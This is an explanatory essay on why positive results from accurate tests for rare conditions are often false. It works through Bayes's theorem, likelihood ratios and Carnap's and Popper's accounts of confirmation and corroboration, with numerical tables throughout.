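# What a Positive Result from an Accurate Test Says About a Rare Hypothesis

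## Why an accurate test for a rare condition can be wrong about most positives

A diagnostic test sorts cases into positives and negatives. Examples include a blood test for a disease and a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. A positive result is evidence for a hypothesis about the case, such as that the patient has the disease. The probability of the hypothesis after a positive result depends on how often the test errs and how common the condition is among the people tested. If the condition is rare enough, even a test that seldom errs will produce more false positives than true ones. Ignoring how rare the condition is is called the base-rate fallacy.

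Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it comes out positive for 95% of the people who have the disease and 5% of the people who do not. A doctor tests someone picked at random from the population, and the result is positive. Dethier, in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, calculates that the probability that she has the disease is about .019, a little under 2%, though people often say it is 95%.

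### Counting the people

Counting the results for 100,000 people shows where the 2% comes from. At 1 in 1,000, 100 of them have the disease, and the test catches 95. Of the 99,900 people without the disease, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Tests negative | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

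So 5,090 people test positive and 95 of them, or 1.9%, have the disease. There are about 53 false positives for each true one, even though the test is working as it should. Healthy people outnumber sick people by 999 to 1, so the 5% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 95% of sick people who do.

The same table illustrates the standard terms. The *base rate* is the share of people in the tested population who have the disease, 100 in 100,000 or 0.1%. In the first column, 95 of the 100 sick people test positive. This 95% is the test's *sensitivity*, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true. In the second column, 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people test positive. This 5% is the *false-positive rate*, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false. (Medical writers often quote the *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false-positive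 rate, here 95%.) The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are true positives, 95 of the 5,090 in the top row. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up, perhaps because both have the same 95 people in the numerator, but sensitivity divides by the number of sick people and positive predictive value divides by the number of positive results.

The *prior probability* is the probability that she has the disease before anyone knows her test result, and the *posterior probability* is the probability after taking the result into account. Here the prior equals the base rate and the posterior equals the positive predictive value, but only because the doctor chose her at random. Doctors usually order a test because they already suspect something. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a patient with a distinctive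 rash and a high fever. The disease is far more common among people with those symptoms, so her prior is well above 0.1% and her posterior is above 1.9%.

A better test or a higher base rate helps, but most positives can still be false. Scientific American describes a hypothetical test that never misses a case and gives a false positive to only 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it produces one true positive and about 10 false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of having the disease. The University of Dundee's *Example*, adapted from a 2010 guide for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, uses a higher base rate, with 100 sick people in a population of 10,000. Its test has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so 99 of the 594 positives are true, or about 17%.

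Police in Wales met this arithmetic in 2017, when they ran facial-recognition software on footage of about 170,000 football fans at the Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and Scientific American puts the number of false flags at 2,297. That leaves 173 correct ones, a positive predictive value of 7%. Yet the false flags came to only about 1.4% of the crowd, so the software was right about nearly all of the innocent people it scanned. (Its sensitivity is another matter, since these figures leave out any wanted people whom it missed.)

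### Bayes's theorem and the odds

Counting gives the answer for one set of numbers. Bayes's theorem, a rule of probability that dates from the eighteenth century, gives it for any. Write H for the hypothesis that the person has the disease and + for the positive result. Then P(+ | H), the probability of a positive result given H, is the sensitivity, and P(+ | not-H) is the false-positive rate. The patient wants to know P(H | +), the posterior, and the theorem says that

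P(H | +) = P(H) × P(+ | H) / ( P(H) × P(+ | H) + P(not-H) × P(+ | not-H) )

= 0.001 × 0.95 / ( 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05 )

= 0.00095 / 0.0509 ≈ 0.019.

The numerator is the share of the whole population who are sick and test positive, 95 in 100,000. The denominator adds the healthy people who test positive, for a total of 5,090 in 100,000. These are the same counts as before, expressed as fractions of the population.

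The calculation is easier still with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Write out the theorem for H, write it out again for not-H, and divide the first by the second. The two denominators are the same and cancel, which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For this test it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19: a positive result is 19 times as probable if the person is sick as it is if she is healthy. The prior odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, or roughly 1 to 53. To get back to a probability, divide 19 by 19 + 999, and the answer is 1.9% once more.

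Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of lecture slides on psychological diagnosis, describes the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence. The attraction of the odds form is that it keeps this strength apart from everything else. The 19 belongs to the test and the 1 to 999 belongs to the population. Hold the test fixed, change only the population, and the posterior moves a very long way:

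| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after a positive | Posterior probability | False positives per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1/20 | 1 to 19 | 19 to 19 | 50% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% | 5.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 to 999 | 19 to 999 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1/100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | 19 to 99,999 | 0.02% | 5,263 |

(The table assumes that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same from one population to the next, which for a real test is something to check.)

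The popular answer is right in the top row. Someone who concludes from a test's 95% accuracy that a positive is 95% likely to be true has in effect assumed that half of the people who take the test are sick. In the bottom row, a positive result multiplies the probability of disease by almost 19 but raises it to only about 1 in 5,300. Such a result "confirms" the disease if the word means making it much more probable than it was, but not if it means making it probable.

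### The break-even rule

At what point does a positive result make the disease more probable than not? The second row of the table sits exactly on the line. The prior odds are 1 to 19, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the posterior is even. In general "more probable than not" means posterior odds greater than 1, and the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. So a positive makes the hypothesis more probable than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds *against* it:

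sensitivity / false-positive rate > (1 − prior) / prior.

For a randomly chosen person, the prior is the base rate, so a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong only if true positives outnumber false ones.

Vrieze compares two clinics that use the same test, which has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 10%, giving a likelihood ratio of 8.75. In clinic B, a quarter of the patients have the disease. The odds against disease are 3 to 1, well below the likelihood ratio, so a patient who tests positive has a 74% probability of having it. In clinic A, only 1 patient in 100 has the disease, so the odds against it are 99 to 1 and the probability after a positive test is only 8%. A clinician who moved from B to A and kept trusting positives would go from being right about three times in four to being wrong more than nine times in ten.

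For the 1-in-1,000 disease, the odds against are 999 to 1, so a positive result makes the disease more likely than not only if the test's likelihood ratio is above 999. The actual ratio is 19. If the sensitivity stayed at 95%, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.95 / 999, or about 0.095%. That is roughly one false positive for every 1,050 healthy people, whereas the actual test produces one for every 20, so the rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 50.

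Better sensitivity would barely help. If the test caught every case and kept its false-positive rate of 5%, the posterior would rise only from 1.87% to 1.96%, because it would add just 5 true positives per 100,000 people tested, against 4,995 false positives. Even with perfect sensitivity, a positive result for this disease is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below 1 in 999. As a rule of thumb, most positives for a rare condition will be wrong unless the false-positive rate is roughly below the base rate.

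Even odds are a natural threshold for diagnosis, but not a mandatory one. Vrieze first uses this threshold, then notes that it ignores the consequences of different decisions.

### What the word "accuracy" hides

In technical usage, the *accuracy* of a test usually means the share of all cases it gets right. The test above gives 95 true positives and 94,905 true negatives out of 100,000 cases, so its accuracy is 95%. A test that called everyone negative would be wrong about the 100 sick people and right about the other 99,900. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, almost five percentage points higher, even though it would never detect the condition.

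The trouble is that accuracy is a weighted average, and the base rate sets the weights:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, specificity gets 99.9% of the weight. Raising sensitivity from zero to 100% would raise accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. A single accuracy figure is therefore almost no guide to whether the test can detect the disease. It also does not give the positive predictive value, which is 1.9% for the real test.

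A real test can classify fewer people correctly than a rule that always says "no". Vrieze gives figures for the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, at two cut-off scores. With the lower cut-off and a base rate of 45%, the scale classifies 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always saying "no". With the same cut-off and a base rate of 16%, the scale gets 74% right, compared with 84% for always saying "no". The scale misses no true cases at the 16% base rate, so all its errors are false positives, and only 38% of its positives are true.

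Switching from always saying "no" to using a test gains one correct answer for every true positive and loses one for every false positive. The test therefore gets more cases right than always saying "no" exactly when its true positives outnumber its false ones, which is the same as the break-even condition. At the 16% base rate, the higher cut-off in Vrieze's figures is at the break-even point. Half of its positives are true, and its accuracy is 84%, the same as always saying "no".

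Psychologists in Minneapolis were making this comparison in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, addressed psychological tests in general, which clinicians then relied on for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. They pointed out that tables of past experience alone often allow quite accurate predictions, so a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates would by themselves. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, wrote out the algebraic proofs that the 1955 paper only alludes to.

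The test for the 1-in-1,000 disease fails this standard, with 95,000 correct decisions against 99,900 for calling everyone healthy. But the standard seems too harsh as a measure of usefulness. The test puts 95 of the 100 sick people into a group of 5,090, and a doctor with a slower and better test would much rather start with that group than with all 100,000 people. Counting correct decisions also treats a missed case and a false positive as equally bad, which they often are not. The standard does, however, identify tests whose high accuracy comes entirely from the rarity of the condition.

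According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to equate the sensitivity of a sign with its predictive accuracy, in effect reading down the column when they needed to read across the row. Meehl and Rosen complained that, for the great majority of tests, a reader could hardly work out from the published literature whether the test did better than the base rates. The first reason they gave was that authors virtually never reported the base rates.

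## Two meanings of "confirms": added support and resulting probability

A positive result for the 1-in-1,000 disease is evidence that the patient has it, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.9%, almost nineteenfold. But there is still a 98.1% probability that she is healthy, so her doctor should expect that she is.

Philosophers of science have used the word "confirm" for both relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses a positive test for a very rare disease to show that they come apart, and Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, use a positive AIDS test for the same purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew the distinction in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and sharpened it in the preface to the second edition, in 1962. There he separated the *firmness* of a hypothesis, which is how probable it is on the evidence, from its *increase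 of firmness*, which is how much the evidence has added. A shorter name for the increase is *support*. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

E supports H if P(H | E) > P(H).

H is firm given E if P(H | E) > 1/2.

Support compares the posterior with the prior, whereas firmness compares the posterior with a fixed number and ignores where the probability started. Here are both hypotheses about the patient, before the test and after each possible result:

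| Hypothesis | Before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| No disease | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.995% |

A positive result supports "disease" and lowers the probability of "no disease", but "no disease" is still probable enough to count as firm. Carnap left the threshold for firmness open, and Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, expects it to be close to 1. If the threshold is raised to 99%, "no disease" is firm before the test, but neither hypothesis is firm after a positive result.

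### Reasons for keeping them apart

The statistician I. J. Good objected in 1968 to using "confirms" to mean firmness. He held that we should not say evidence has confirmed a hypothesis if it made the hypothesis less probable, even if the hypothesis is still close to certain. For example, a positive test lowers the probability of "no disease" from 99.9% to 98.1%, and it would be odd to tell the patient that a positive result has confirmed she does not have the disease.

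The last two columns of the table show another problem with firmness. "No disease" is firm after either result, so on this reading the test confirms that she is healthy whatever the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, and might also take the absence of a report as confirming it, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into silence. This cannot happen with support, because if a positive result supports a hypothesis, a negative one must count against it. The prior is an average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the two results, so the posteriors cannot both be higher than the prior.

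But added support is not enough either, because a hypothesis can easily gain support and still be improbable. The hypothesis that a card drawn from a full pack is the queen of hearts has a probability of 1 in 52. This rises to 1 in 12 when the dealer reveals that the card is a jack, queen or king, and to 1 in 4 when she reveals that it is a queen. Both announcements support the hypothesis, but the odds are still three to one against it. Salmon points out more generally that evidence could keep confirming a hypothesis without its probability ever exceeding a quarter.

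The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives an example in which looking only at support would mislead someone. A man expects a bottle of wine for his birthday from friends who know he likes red. He gives red a probability of 90%, and white and rosé 5% each. He then learns that the bottle is Austrian, and most Austrian wine is white or rosé. The probability of red falls to 87%, while white and rosé rise to about 6.5% each. The news supports white and rosé and counts against red, but if he buys new glasses, they should still be red-wine glasses.

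In ordinary speech, "confirms" probably means neither added support alone nor high resulting probability alone. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, considers the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row. Heads on the first toss doubles the hypothesis's probability, but nobody would say that the toss had confirmed it. Maher also points out that if high resulting probability were enough, rain would confirm that triangles have three sides, since that is certain whether or not it rains. Hájek and Joyce think that the ordinary notion has elements of both, which seems right. This makes "the test confirmed the diagnosis" easy to misread. A listener will normally take it to mean that the diagnosis is now probable, when the speaker may be entitled to say only that it is more probable than before.

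Specialists have made the same slip. In his first edition, Carnap used increase of firmness to decide *whether* evidence confirms a hypothesis and firmness to measure *how far* it does. In that vocabulary, the positive result confirms the disease, whose degree of confirmation is 0.019, and disconfirms "no disease", whose degree of confirmation is 0.981. (Karl Popper had pressed the distinction against him in 1954.)

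Carl Hempel, whose 1945 papers were among the first modern studies of confirmation, held that one piece of evidence cannot confirm two incompatible hypotheses. This is true if "confirms" means making a hypothesis more likely than not, since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have probabilities above one half. But the same evidence can raise the probability of both. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection of unknown origin, a bacterial cause becomes less likely and several rival viral diagnoses become more likely.

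Carnap concluded that Hempel had mixed up the two notions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is uncharitable, because firmness satisfies all three general conditions that Hempel kept. Maher, however, points out that Hempel also held that a single instance confirms a generalisation, as one black raven confirms that all ravens are black. One raven may raise the probability of that generalisation but can hardly make it probable, so Hempel does seem to have needed both notions.

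### Three measures of support

A result either supports a hypothesis or does not, but there is more than one way to measure how much it does. Suppose two patients take the test, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. One is the randomly chosen person, whose prior is 0.001. The other comes from a clinic where half of the patients have the disease, so her prior is 0.5. Both test positive, which raises the probability of disease to 0.0187 for the first patient and 0.95 for the second. Which patient's result supported the disease more depends on the measure used.

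| Measure of support | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: posterior − prior | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| Ratio: posterior / prior | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Likelihood ratio: sensitivity / false-positive rate | 19 | 19 |

Measured by the difference, the positive result added about 25 times as much support for disease in the clinic patient's case as in the random patient's. Measured by the ratio, it added about 10 times as much in the random patient's case, and measured by the likelihood ratio, it added the same amount in both. The three measures agree on direction, since a posterior above the prior makes the difference positive and both ratios greater than 1. But two people who disagree about whether a positive result is stronger evidence for a rare disease or for a common one may only be using different measures.

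The difference is the most literal measure of how much probability the evidence added. Its advantage is that gains can be summed. If a patient cannot have both flu and measles, the gain for "flu or measles" is the gain for flu plus the gain for measles. Its drawback is that it makes nearly all evidence for rare hypotheses look weak. To raise the random patient's probability by 0.45, as the ordinary test did for the clinic patient, a test would need a likelihood ratio of about 820.

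One argument for the ratio is that it measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the result than one would expect without it, since by Bayes's theorem posterior / prior = P(+ | H) / P(+). A sick patient has a 0.95 probability of testing positive. This is about 19 times the overall probability of a positive for a random member of the population (0.0509), but only 1.9 times that for a clinic patient (0.5). However, the prior limits how large the ratio can be, because no posterior can exceed 1. With a prior of 0.5, the ratio cannot exceed 2 even for a test that never errs, so the clinic patient's 1.9 is close to the maximum.

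The ratio also treats a hypothesis and its negation unevenly. For the random patient, the probability of disease goes up by a factor of 18.7 while the probability of "no disease" goes down by less than 2%, though these describe the same change in belief. The difference is symmetric, at +0.018 and −0.018, and so is the likelihood ratio, at 19 and 1/19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that the objections to the ratio are compelling, while the difference and the likelihood ratio both have recent defenders. A fourth measure, which divides the gain in probability by the largest gain possible, also has recent defenders. It gives 0.018 and 0.90 for the two patients, so like the difference, it is larger for the second.

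The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds, and it does not depend on the prior. If two tests err independently both among the sick and among the healthy, the support that one gives, measured this way, does not depend on the result of the other. The difference and the ratio lack this property, because the first result changes the prior for the second. A laboratory can report the likelihood ratio without knowing anything about the patient, which is a good reason to prefer it for describing a test.

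It may be a mistake to look for a single best measure of support, though. Hájek and Joyce describe a view, which Joyce holds, that the various measures capture complementary notions of support. In their example, a town has 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the hypothesis is that Ellen, a randomly chosen citizen, is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.992 to 1, and so does learning that she is a Catholic. The two facts are therefore equally good evidence on every measure that compares the probability before learning a fact with the probability after. They differ if we instead compare learning each fact with learning that it is false. If Ellen is not a Baptist, the probability that she is not a Buddhist drops to 0.2, but if she is not a Catholic, it hardly changes. Whether she is a Baptist therefore makes far more difference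 to the hypothesis, which is consistent with the two facts being equally good evidence on the first comparison.

The same goes for the two patients. The manager of a screening programme wants the ratio if she is asking how many times more common the disease is among people who test positive than in the population. A doctor who asks how much the result should change her estimate of the probability that one patient is sick wants the difference.

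### Royall's three questions

The statistician Richard Royall based his account of evidence on distinctions of this kind. According to *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critical post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, he separates three questions about data: what to believe, how to act, and whether the data are evidence of some claim. He uses the *law of likelihood* to answer the third. Another post on the blog, *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), states the law, under which data support hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H0 if and only if the data are more probable under H1 than under H0. On many accounts, including Royall's, the likelihood ratio also measures the strength of that evidence.

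Adherents of this view, who call themselves likelihoodists, hold that a test result on its own shows only how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A positive result favours "disease" over "no disease" by 19 to 1 for both the random patient and the clinic patient. What to believe also depends on the prior, so the probability of disease is 1.9% for the random patient and 95% for the clinic patient. What to do depends on the consequences of each mistake as well. At 1.9%, a doctor might reasonably order a cheap second test, but it would be reckless to operate.

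A Bayesian can accept this arithmetic and treat the 19 as the amount of support for the disease. Likelihoodists hold that the 19 only compares one hypothesis with another, and that a result can support a hypothesis only relative to an alternative.

One complaint about the likelihoodist answer is that it does not tell the patient whether she is sick, which is what she wants to know. Telling someone with a 1.9% probability of disease that the result is "19 to 1 in favour" invites her to conclude that she is probably sick. The likelihoodist can reply that two doctors who disagree about her prior can still agree on the 19, and that each can multiply it by their own prior odds. That is a fair reason to report the number, but a weak reason to report it alone.

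A second difficulty is that the law favours hypotheses made to fit the result. Suppose the patient is healthy but has something in her blood that always turns this test positive. The positive result has a probability of 1 under that hypothesis but only 0.95 if she has the disease, so by the law it favours the blood hypothesis over the disease. Likelihoodists can accept this and point out that the law doesn't determine what to believe. The blood hypothesis may have a tiny prior, and a ratio of 1 to 0.95 is hardly any evidence. The reply works, but it relies on the prior to exclude silly hypotheses, and critics wanted an account of evidence that would itself exclude some of them.

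The law is also clearest for simple hypotheses, which assign each possible result a definite probability. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* criticizes its advocates for tending to restrict it to these. "No disease" is not obviously simple. Suppose that a tenth of healthy people carry an antibody that triggers the test 41% of the time, and that the other nine-tenths test positive only 1% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5%, as before. In a town with twice as many carriers, it is 9%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 10.6. So although the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is, it can depend on the makeup of the healthy population. A likelihoodist can avoid this by comparing the disease separately with "healthy and a carrier" and "healthy and not a carrier", but then there is no single answer to whether the result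 is strong evidence that she is sick.

### When a positive lowers the probability

A positive result need not support the hypothesis at all. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so they fall whenever the ratio is below 1, that is, whenever

sensitivity < false-positive rate.

A positive result raises the probability of disease if the test flags a larger share of sick people than of healthy people. This holds for any prior other than 0 or 1. If the two rates are equal, the probability stays the same. High sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee that a positive result supports disease. If a test flags 90% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, a positive result makes disease slightly less likely.

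No laboratory would sell such a test under its proper name, but the condition can hold unnoticed when people apply a good test to a broader hypothesis than the one it was built for. Imagine that an infection comes in two strains, with strain A rare and strain B common, and that a test for strain A gives these results among 100,000 people:

| | People | Share who test positive | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|
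| Strain A | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Strain B | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Not infected | 89,900 | 5% | 4,495 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 4,690 |

In this example, strain B suppresses whatever causes false positives in uninfected people. A positive result raises the probability of strain A from 0.1% to 95 / 4,690, or 2.0%, but lowers the probability of infection with either strain from 10.1% to 195 / 4,690, or 4.2%. As a test for infection with either strain, the test has a sensitivity of 195 / 10,100, or 1.9%, well below its false-positive rate of 5%.

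Anyone with strain A is infected, so this result supports a hypothesis but counts against one of its consequences. Hempel held that evidence for a hypothesis is evidence for all its consequences, and Salmon thought intuition misleads people most on this point. The rule holds for firmness, because a consequence is always at least as probable as the hypothesis that entails it. Here, infection is 4.2% probable and strain A is 2.0% probable. The rule fails for support. A doctor who reasoned that the result supported strain A, and therefore infection, would be wrong, because the result makes infection less probable.

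## Popper's view: corroboration is not probability

Karl Popper thought that scientists should propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them. A theory that survives severe tests gains *corroboration*, his word for how well it has stood up to testing so far. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) argues that degree of corroboration is not a probability, whereas many philosophers of his time would have said that such a theory had become more probable. His argument, which he first published in 1954, depends on the difference between support and firmness.

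### The die and the counters

The hypothesis that the next throw of a fair die will be a six has a probability of 1/6. If we learn that the number will be even, the probability of "six" rises to 1/3, and the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The information supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable.

Suppose the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis were the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Then the information would support "six" to degree 1/3 and "not six" to degree 2/3, so it would give more support to the hypothesis it counts against. Popper compared this to claiming that one thing is warm, that another is not, and that the second is warmer than the first.

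Similarly, the patient's positive result supports the diagnosis but leaves "no disease" far more probable. If the degree of support were the posterior probability, the result would support "no disease" about 53 times as strongly as it supports the diagnosis.

Popper added the die example in 1959, and his 1954 paper used coloured counters instead. In one of its examples, a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and we learn that it is blue or yellow. The probability that it is "blue or green" stays at 1/2, and so does the probability that it is "blue or red". Together, the two statements mean that the counter is blue, and the probability of that rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence therefore supports the conjunction but neither of its parts. A conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts, so degree of support cannot be a probability.

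A Bayesian can accept Popper's whole argument, which shows only that support is not the posterior probability. Support could still be a function of probabilities, and Popper went on to define one. The difference between the posterior and the prior, their ratio, and the likelihood ratio also meet his requirement, since each is higher for "six" than for "not six".

### The exchange with Carnap and Bar-Hillel

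Popper directed the argument at a tradition that included John Maynard Keynes, Harold Jeffreys and Hans Reichenbach, but a ten-line footnote about Carnap drew most of the attention. Carnap had justified applying the rules of probability to "degree of confirmation" by saying that practically all modern theories included them. Popper pointed out that the phrase was a translation of his own German term, which he had introduced to argue that those rules did not apply.

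The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied in 1955. According to Popper, he called the criticism purely verbal and said that Carnap had anticipated all of it. The mathematician John Kemeny suggested much the same in a review. On this view, Carnap was free to call the posterior "degree of confirmation", and Popper was objecting only to the name.

Popper answered that Carnap's theory was self-contradictory because it used support to decide whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, but firmness to measure how strongly. Carnap's book also contained the warm-and-warmer principle, which makes this combination contradictory.

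Bar-Hillel had a point, because the contradiction disappears once the two notions have separate names, which Carnap gave them in 1962. But the dispute was about more than words, since a reader who saw only Carnap's degrees of confirmation for the disease and "no disease" could not tell which one the test result had favoured. Popper argued that this happens because the posterior depends heavily on the prior, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

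### Why Popper prized improbable hypotheses

The more possibilities a statement rules out, the more informative it is and the less likely it is to be true. For a roll of a die, "six" rules out five of the six faces, while "not six" rules out only one. Popper called how much a statement rules out its *content* and measured it as 1 minus the statement's probability. "She is ill or she is not" has a probability of 1 and a content of 0. If scientists wanted only high probabilities, they could get them by saying as little as possible. Popper held that the aim of science is instead "a high informative content, well backed by experience".

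Popper also linked content to testability. Every circle is an ellipse, so the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle cannot be more probable than the hypothesis that it moves in an ellipse. But it takes fewer observations to refute the circle, so he would have had astronomers try it first.

Popper went further for universal laws, arguing that they have zero probability in an infinite universe, whatever the evidence. If so, no amount of testing could raise a law's probability, and scientists would need another way to record its successes. Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch avoided this conclusion by giving simpler laws higher priors while keeping the sum of the priors to at most 1. Popper objected that this would sometimes make a special case more probable than the general law that includes it. This dispute does not affect the patient's case, because the disease has a prior of 1 in 1,000.

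A theory earns corroboration only by passing *severe* tests, which Popper described as sincere attempts to find its faults. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, starts from the same requirement but argues that his followers never showed why anyone should accept it. (Her own notion of severity differs from his.) Popper also gave severity a formula, in work that *Popper's severity of test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing* (2009) dates to 1963. For a hypothesis h and a result e, leaving the background knowledge unstated,

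severity = ( P(e | h) − P(e) ) / ( P(e | h) + P(e) ).

In the 1954 paper he had used the same expression for the power of h to explain e. Its value is high when the hypothesis makes the result probable and the result would otherwise be surprising. For the randomly chosen patient, P(e | h) is 0.95 and P(e) is 0.0509, which gives a severity of 0.90. For the patient from the clinic where half the people are ill, P(e) is 0.5 and the severity is 0.31. The test is the same in both cases, but a positive result is much less surprising at the clinic.

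### The corroboration formula

Popper published more than one formula for corroboration, and thought the choice mattered less than the conditions that a good formula should meet. The simplest is

C(h, e) = ( P(e | h) − P(e) ) / ( P(e | h) − P(h and e) + P(e) ).

For the random patient, P(h and e) is 0.00095, the share of the population who are ill and test positive. So

C = (0.95 − 0.0509) / (0.95 − 0.00095 + 0.0509) = 0.8991 / 0.99995 ≈ 0.90.

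For the clinic patient it is (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.475 + 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.975, or about 0.46. Popper's original 1954 formula gives the same two values when rounded. As the disease gets rarer, corroboration and posterior probability move in opposite directions:

| Prior | Content of "disease" | Posterior after a positive | Corroboration after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
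| 1/20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.90 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |

A corroboration of 0.90 therefore means that the hypothesis had high content and correctly predicted a result that was otherwise unlikely. It does not mean that the patient is probably ill. In the bottom row, corroboration is 0.90 even though the odds against the disease are more than 5,000 to 1.

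The clinic patient's score is lower partly because no hypothesis can score more than its content. Her score is 92% of its maximum of 0.5, and the random patient's is 90% of its maximum of 0.999, so relative to their maximums the two scores are almost equal.

The same limit keeps the corroboration of "no disease" very low, even after a negative test. For a random member of the population, this hypothesis has a content of only 0.001. If she tests negative, the probability that she is healthy rises to 99.995%, but the corroboration of "no disease" is just 0.00095. If she tests positive, the corroboration is about −0.02. Popper would not have found this odd, since it takes no boldness to guess that a stranger does not have a rare disease. But she mainly wants to know whether she has the disease, and she can't learn that from the corroboration scores.

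### Sprenger's impossibility results

Popper intended his formula to reward improbable hypotheses. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, shows that it rewards probable ones instead when P(e | h) and P(e) are held fixed. The table seems to show the formula working as Popper intended, but P(e) changes from row to row because positive results are more common where the disease is more common.

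In a hypothetical population, 0.1% of people have disease A, 5% have disease B, and nobody has both. Either disease makes a positive result 95% probable, and 10% of the population tests positive. A positive result then gives A a corroboration of 0.81 and B a corroboration of 0.85. The more common disease scores higher even though both make the result equally probable, so A's extra content does not raise its score.

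Sprenger asks whether any measure that depends only on P(e | h), P(e) and P(h) can reward both successful prediction and content. His condition for successful prediction compares mutually exclusive hypotheses. If two of them predict the result equally well, the one whose negation predicts it less well is better corroborated. In the example, 5.5% of people without B test positive, compared with 9.9% of people without A, so B is better corroborated. Sprenger proves that any measure that meets this condition always gives the more probable of two such hypotheses the higher score. Such a measure cannot meet even a weak requirement that greater content should sometimes not lower the score.

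His other result relies on two different conditions. Adding irrelevant data to the evidence should not change a hypothesis's corroboration, and adding an untested claim to the hypothesis should not raise its corroboration. An interference pattern may corroborate the wave theory of light, but it should not corroborate "light is a wave and the chicken came before the egg" any better. A measure of this kind that meets both conditions can never give the less probable of two equally successful hypotheses a higher score.

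A Popperian could give up one of the conditions, though Sprenger thinks that would be arbitrary. It might be better to use a theory's content to decide what to test next. Popper advised scientists to keep the most improbable of the surviving theories and test it further, and they can follow that advice without also counting the theory's content toward its score after a test.

Sprenger suggests comparing a hypothesis with its best rival instead of lumping all its rivals together. In the earlier example of the antibody that triggers the test, 41% of healthy carriers test positive. The patient's positive result favours disease over "healthy" by 19 to 1, but over "healthy and a carrier" by only 2.3 to 1.

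### Is the patient's test a Popperian test?

Popper wrote mainly about theories such as Newton's and Einstein's, but that alone does not rule out applying corroboration to a claim about one person, such as "this patient has the disease." He applied his formula to a single throw of a die, where "six" has a degree of corroboration of 3/8 given that the number is even, 4/7 given that it is above four, and 1/10 given only that it is not two. He also thought that ordinary claims about single things go beyond what anyone observes. A diagnosis is similar to his example "This container contains water," which people can test but never verify, because calling something water implies how it will behave in future.

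Popper wanted improbable theories that explained something, so it is harder to see the diagnosis as bold. Its content is 0.999 only because the disease is rare. Someone could make the same improbable claim about each of 100,000 strangers without knowing anything about them.

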